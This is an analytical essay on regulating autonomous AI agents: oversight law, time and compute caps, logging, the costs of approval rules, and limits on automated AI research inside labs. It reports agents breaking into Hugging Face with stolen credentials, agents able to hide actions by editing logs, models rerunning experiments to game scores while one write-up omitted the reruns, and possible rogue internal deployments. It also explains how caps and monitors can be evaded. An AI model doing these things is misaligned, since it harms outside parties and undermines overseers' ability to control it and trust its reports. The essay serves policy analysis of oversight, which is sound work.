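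The classifier's mistakes suggest where human review would help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what she meant, so she is the right person to ask. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A law could similarly accept an automated check for most actions and require human review for a short list of them, such as payments above a set amount.

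### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

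The Act has no separate rules for agents, and Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual actions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent could therefore rank job applicants overnight, as long as a recruiter can understand, reverse and stop what it does. The billing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the company also used it to decide which customers deserve credit. That change of purpose could also give the company the provider's duties.

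The oversight duty depends mainly on what people use a system for, so the same model can be subject to it in one job but not another. The duty may not produce good oversight. Article 14 expects the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, but the developers who knew most about agents' security problems were no more careful than others in approving agents' actions. The overseer also has to be able to reach the stop button, and Yue's was on a different device.

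The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre criticises the law for exempting military AI and for being hard to enforce against American companies.

### Six half-hour sessions

A cap on running time is simple to state but easy to avoid. If the law limits unattended runs to 30 minutes and the billing job takes three hours, the scaffold can split the job into six sessions, with a notes file to carry information between them and a timer to start each one. Always-on agents already work in much the same way. Every session stays within the limit, although nobody has checked anything. If each of the five restarts takes two minutes, the job takes ten minutes longer.

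American banking law has a similar problem. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The rules add together a customer's deposits over a day, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A cap on agents' running time could likewise apply to the total for all sessions that work from the same instruction or the same notes, with the clock restarting only when a person has looked at the work and decided to continue. The cloud provider could supply the session times but might never see the notes, so the company would have to keep its own records.

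A cap on steps is no easier to apply, because an agent can put fifty commands in a script and run the script as one step. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as a single action because it has to judge their combined effect, but counting steps this way would let an agent get around the cap by chaining commands.

Hardware could enforce a cap that splitting work into shorter sessions wouldn't evade. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until someone renews the licence. If an agent's three hours of work were split into six half-hour sessions, such a chip would count all six, but it would also count everything else it was running. These chips could limit a data centre's total computation, but they couldn't distinguish one agent working for three hours from six customers with half an hour each.

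Companies that develop language models already limit how much each customer can use them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers reported hitting a usage limit before finishing a task, and 25% reported losing progress when an agent's memory unexpectedly reset. A fixed legal cap would add to these interruptions, and it would stop agents that were doing well as well as those making no progress.

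A cap that applies only when there are signs of trouble would be less disruptive. In auto mode, the agent stops and brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the program ends. The law could also require a pause when a job takes much longer than expected. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted this kind of pause, compared with 20% of the other developers.

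A time cap protects people better from slow harm than from fast harm. It would not have protected Yue's inbox, which the agent began emptying within minutes. The Hugging Face incident lasted for days, so a compulsory daily review would have given somebody several chances to stop it.

### A compute cap that no single agent reaches

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations a second limits how fast an AI system may run. To compare the cap with an ordinary agent, suppose the model needs 2 × 10¹² operations for each token, which is about right for a model that uses a trillion of its weights at a time. An agent that produces 100 tokens a second then uses

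2 × 10¹² × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

The cap is 500,000 times as high, so it limits only very large collectives. It would never affect the billing agent, or the OpenAI employee whose agents did 71 hours of work in a day.

Whether half a million agents count as a collective depends on how Aguirre adds up computation. His appendix *Compute accounting technical details* counts all the computations that could have changed a given output. Agents that exchange messages therefore count together, while two customers' agents on the same chips count separately if neither can affect the other. In the Hugging Face incident, the group of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board was large enough to break into another company, but at the rate above it would have used only about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is about a four-hundredth of the cap and below 10¹⁸, the level at which Aguirre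 would require developers to report.

Lowering the cap enough to restrain one agent would be impractical, since 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is roughly what a single high-end gaming card can do. *Keep the Future Human* estimates that 10¹⁸ operations a second equals the capacity of about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the full cap would equal that of about 100,000.

For clusters of that size, inspection is fairly practical. Aguirre would start with quarterly estimates from developers and later require chips to attach a cryptographic proof of the computation behind each output. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. Working out which computations influenced each other is harder. The appendix allows developers to approximate the figure by the speed of the whole cluster, which would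 treat a data centre serving a million unrelated customers as one very large AI system.

The cap would also weaken over time unless the international agency Aguirre proposes lowered it. He cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that held for agents, a collective that needs 10²⁰ operations a second today would need about 10¹⁸ in five years (2.5⁵ is about 98). The cap's main attraction is that it would place almost no burden on ordinary users. It is meant to stop superintelligence and does little to restrict the unattended use of existing models.

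### Tracing an action to a person

Logs let a company find out afterwards what happened and who was responsible, but they do not stop an agent from acting. An inspector needs them to check most of the other limits. Senator Warner's proposed registry and the shutdown rules in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would also depend on knowing who each agent belongs to.

*PegasusAI Studio* separates identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorisation, which determines what the agent may do alone. The billing engineer's arrangement confuses the two. Her agent uses her password, so the database records its changes under her name. If the agent had its own account, with her listed as the responsible person, the company could distinguish her work from the agent's and cancel its access without locking her out.

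When one agent delegates a job to another, the second agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so everything it does appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent hands over the work, while the person's original request is still available. A log would similarly need to keep the original instruction and the person's name each time an agent delegates work.

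This kind of tracing fails when an agent uses stolen credentials, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, because the log then names the wrong person. An agent that can edit its own log can also hide what it did, so the log should be kept on a system the agent cannot reach. The log should record both the action the user approved and the action that ran, because the two may differ, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls approval laundering.

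Logging is inexpensive, but Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents do. The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback than the expense, because a complete record of a personal assistant's work would include its owner's messages, purchases and medical appointments. A law that required such records would also have to limit who could read them and for how long.

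### What the limits would cost

A restriction on agents would now affect many more people than the small number of enthusiasts it would have affected a few years ago. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. People who don't write software are also starting to use agents. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

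Approving ten important actions a day for a personal agent, at eight seconds each, takes 80 seconds, which most people would probably accept to control their own bank account. The problem arises when the agent asks for approval of everything. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how much is at stake and whether they can be undone. The agent would carry out reversible actions and report the important ones in a digest, apply a fixed rule to small irreversible ones, and interrupt the user only for actions that are both serious and irreversible.

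The loss would be greater for coding agents. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) with auto mode. If a law ended auto mode and reversed that gain, output by this measure would fall by about a fifth. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These figures come from the vendor, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer.

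The burden of an approval rule depends heavily on when the law requires approval. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. A rule that required approval of each action would end this practice or force Nuro to hire a night shift. If the law instead required a person to review the result before it affected anyone else, the burden would be small, because Nuro's engineers already do this. The agents would have to run in a sandbox overnight, and they could not do jobs that depend on outside contact before morning.

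Strict approval rules can also make people less safe. According to Anthropic, about a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were starting to bypass the checks. Even if a law forbade bypassing, a company would have trouble detecting an engineer who wrote a short program to press "approve".

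Supervision is tiring even when people do it willingly. Nearly two thirds of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. A law that required more supervision would therefore replace some of the labour that agents save with work that many people find harder.

### Resilience instead of limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that limits on AI should be the main protection. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations, which change more slowly, will determine how fast it affects society. They want a broad range of defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*,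 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, highly autonomous species.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overwhelm every obstacle, and includes some of the AI industry's strongest critics, since they rely mainly on slowing capabilities. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to limit AI adoption to protect them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

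For the billing agent, resilience might mean a bank that can reverse 400 refunds within two days, a database that is backed up daily and a court that settles disputes quickly. Limits on use depend on somebody applying them to each agent. These protections would work even if the engineer ignored every rule about agents, since a bank's safeguards, for example, apply to every payment. They would also protect against careless people, and they suit a world in which capable models remain widely available, which Kapoor and colleagues expect.

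The speed of adoption is some evidence against relying on organisations' slowness to provide time. Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team customers, and began the change a week later. Ten million people also set up an agent in six weeks. But signing up for a consumer product is much easier than letting an agent run a hospital's accounts, which institutions may well take years to do.

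The disagreement with people who want a ban is largely about whether the worst harm is recoverable. If an agent could do something that no institution survived, resilience would have to include measures that prevent the action. Restricted credentials and reserved approvals can prevent some such actions without limiting the model, so they fit the approach of Kapoor and colleagues better than a cap on capability would.

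## Autonomous AI research inside laboratories

AI developers have already handed much of their own research to agents, though slow institutions may delay the spread of agents through hospitals and banks. This use matters most to anyone who wants to slow AI down. Unlike a faster billing agent, a faster research agent may help produce a better model sooner, and that model can power better research agents. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form, in which progress becomes too fast for people to follow, is called an intelligence explosion.

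Suppose a company takes 12 months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research. However many generations follow, the total time stays below

12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 24 months

If each generation instead made research 10% faster, ten generations would take nearly seven years. Chips and the length of training runs would interrupt the speedup at some point in either case, so much depends on how much each generation speeds up research.

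Companies also have a strong motive to stop supervising this work. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that whoever automates research first could gain a decisive advantage. Rules on public products would not stop them, because their research agents are their own models used inside the company, a practice called internal deployment.

### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" is a level on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI has automated each.

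| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Nothing, or occasional help | Essentially all the work |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
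| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

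Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, though the resulting error could be in either direction. When Anthropic had a model classify its customers' tool calls, the model tended to classify calls as having human involvement when they had none, and the same mistake here would make the 26% figure too low. The steep rise since February may also overstate the agent's improvement, because a task counts in full as soon as it moves from level 3 to level 4, even if the agent has improved only slightly.

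*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, in which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

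For a rule on autonomy, the source of the speedup matters more than its size. According to a summary by Globaia, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If agents instantly completed the 26% of work that Claude leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If research speed doubled, most of the gain would have to come from work that people still direct. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

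Tests of agents working alone also suggest that they still need direction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. This dropped to 15% after Epoch excluded gains from repeated runs and adjusted for the fact that Sol's technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention them. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training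 did better but still did not match the human technique.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less structured task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In each run, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, it mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew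 that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But bias does not easily explain the graders' specific complaints, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

Agents can therefore do much of the engineering, while people still supply most of the judgement about what to try, though this may change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

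### Approval before each "material stage"

The rule on automated research in ControlAI's draft British bill depends on supervision more than the rest of the bill does. Clause 6 would require the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant", an objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The clause defines this research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do a substantial amount of AI research and development. The definition covers choosing hypotheses, training and testing models, producing training data, designing rewards, managing whole projects and developing specialised chips.

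A system acts with material autonomy if it meets both parts of a test:

- it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and
- no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in such research. The maximum penalties are the same as for building superintelligence and include life imprisonment. Prosecutors would not have to show that the work improved any model.

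Suppose a team wants to find out why its model loses track of instructions in long conversations. The team approves a one-page plan each morning. During the day, agents choose, run and interpret 40 experiments. After the twelfth, the agents abandon the plan's explanation and start testing another.

The agents clearly meet the first part of the test, because they design the experiments. They would probably meet it even if they only suggested experiments and the team usually agreed, since that would be a material influence. Almost any useful research agent will meet this part, so the outcome depends on the second part, and mostly on what counts as a "material stage".

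| If a material stage is | Stages that day | Stages approved in advance | Material autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day | 1 | 1 | Arguably not |
| A change of hypothesis or method | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A single experiment | 40 | None, unless the plan lists them | Yes |

Even under the first reading, the team could still breach the clause, which requires approval of whichever objectives, agenda, designs or methods the system influenced. If the plan is only to "find out why the model forgets", approving it covers the objective but not the designs that the agents devise later. The team would be safer with a plan to "vary these three training settings, run up to 40 combinations and keep the one with the best score on this test". The agents would still choose each experiment, but a person would have specified the method.

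The second reading seems best, because the clause refers to stages of "direction or design" rather than to every step of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff gain responsibility. Junior employees carry out a task that someone else specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By analogy, a material stage could begin whenever an agent moves from carrying out a specified task to designing the approach or choosing the problem. The team's agents did this when they abandoned the plan's explanation, so under this reading the scaffold would have had to stop and wait for a person.

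On that reading, much of the work at Epoch AI's level 4 would probably involve material autonomy, because people at that level approve outputs, whereas clause 6 requires approval beforehand. Work at level 3 would mostly be lawful because people make the decisions. If METR is right that today's speedup comes from assistance, the clause would not affect most of it. The clause would matter more if companies later wanted to let agents choose the direction of research as well.

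The delay could then be large. If agents reach a new stage every two hours and people approve plans only between nine and five, the agents can work for about ten hours in every 24. A company that sells billing software would see the 14 idle hours as a drawback, but they are the purpose of the rule for someone trying to prevent an intelligence explosion. A company could recover those hours by hiring a night shift to approve plans.

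Clause 6 leaves a gap for careless approval. It requires a "natural person" to give approval, so a manager agent cannot approve the work of other agents, but it does not require that person to understand the plan or even read it. The bill's test for independent skills discounts "nominal or perfunctory" involvement, but clause 6 does not repeat those words. A researcher who approved 40 designs in a minute might therefore keep the company within the law. As agents get better at research, the people who must approve the plans may also become less able to judge them.

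### Bans on AI that improves AI

Other proposals would prohibit self-improvement more directly. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), which relies on CNBC's account of a summary, reports that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

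The agency would license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Khanna consulted safety groups including METR and MIRI.

The rule on controls is fairly easy to apply. An agent that edits the list of actions needing approval has changed its own containment, and a log can record the edit. Self-improvement is harder to identify. When Claude writes training code for a later model, its own weights stay the same. A ban that covers only a model altering itself may therefore miss ordinary laboratory work, while one that covers any help with a successor could reach the more than 90% of Anthropic's research in which Claude at least collaborates. Lorica also raises the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

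Casar's "skinny bill", which would ban only AI that improves AI, would face this problem too. Because the bill has a single prohibition, its effect would depend almost entirely on how it defined "AI that improves AI".

*A Narrow Path* includes a ban on AIs improving other AIs. After the plan appeared online, one reader doubted that the ban was worth including. He thought it would add little protection beyond the plan's other measures, and would be either too unpopular to enact or, in a milder form, too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the ban covered only "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and not AI or other code that people write. A programmer could still legally write a script by hand to tune a model. The authors argued that this limit left most software untouched and greatly reduced the ban's burden.

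The reader answered that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights developers found by optimisation, so the rule would still be fairly onerous. He was right about the systems that matter here. The definition exempts much ordinary software, but it does not distinguish a chatbot that explains an error in a researcher's training code from a thousand agents that run the whole project. Read plainly, the rule would also stop developers from using one model to write training examples for another, which is common practice.

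METR's findings make it harder to choose how broad a ban should be. A ban that removed most of the present speedup would have to cover assistance, so AI researchers would lose coding help. A ban on autonomous research alone would be much easier to accept, but would leave most of that speedup in place. I still expect the narrower ban to be worth having if agents soon take over the choice of experiments, since it is meant to prevent a faster loop in future. If assistance alone can sustain the loop, only limits on training or computing power would slow it much.

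### Models that never leave the laboratory

A law that applies when a company releases a model can miss the period in which the model does the most research. If the company kept its strongest model for internal use only, the law would never apply to that model.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from some misuse, because criminals cannot rent it, but the model can still help build its successor. If the law imposed heavy duties on release and none on internal use, a company would have an extra reason to use its best model for research and sell a weaker one. The company would lose some revenue, but it might accept that if it expected to gain a decisive lead.

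Internal models can also harm outsiders. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran a model that OpenAI had not released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

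Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much supervision such agents receive. IT之家 reports that a monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and these figures alone are not enough to tell which.

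Rules can cover internal use if they apply before a model is released. Aguirre's tiers and Khanna's licences would apply before training, and the Sanders and Casar bill covers deployment inside a company. Clause 14 of the British draft doesn't mention release, though it would not cover research done entirely in California. A regulator could also control which agents may start large training runs. These runs need many chips, so they are easier to find than a scaffold on an engineer's laptop. The company's records should also show who approved each run.

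An outsider would have to see those records. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but METR's experience shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and it also decides when its models have reached its own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Khanna's auditors would report to a government agency instead. The British draft would let inspectors enter a laboratory and test its systems if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence under clause 14, although such grounds may be hard to find when the only evidence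 is inside the laboratory.

Some people inside the laboratories want outside limits. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown. The signatories asked for international measures because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. For the same reason, Anthropic expects its own research figures to change if developers coordinate.
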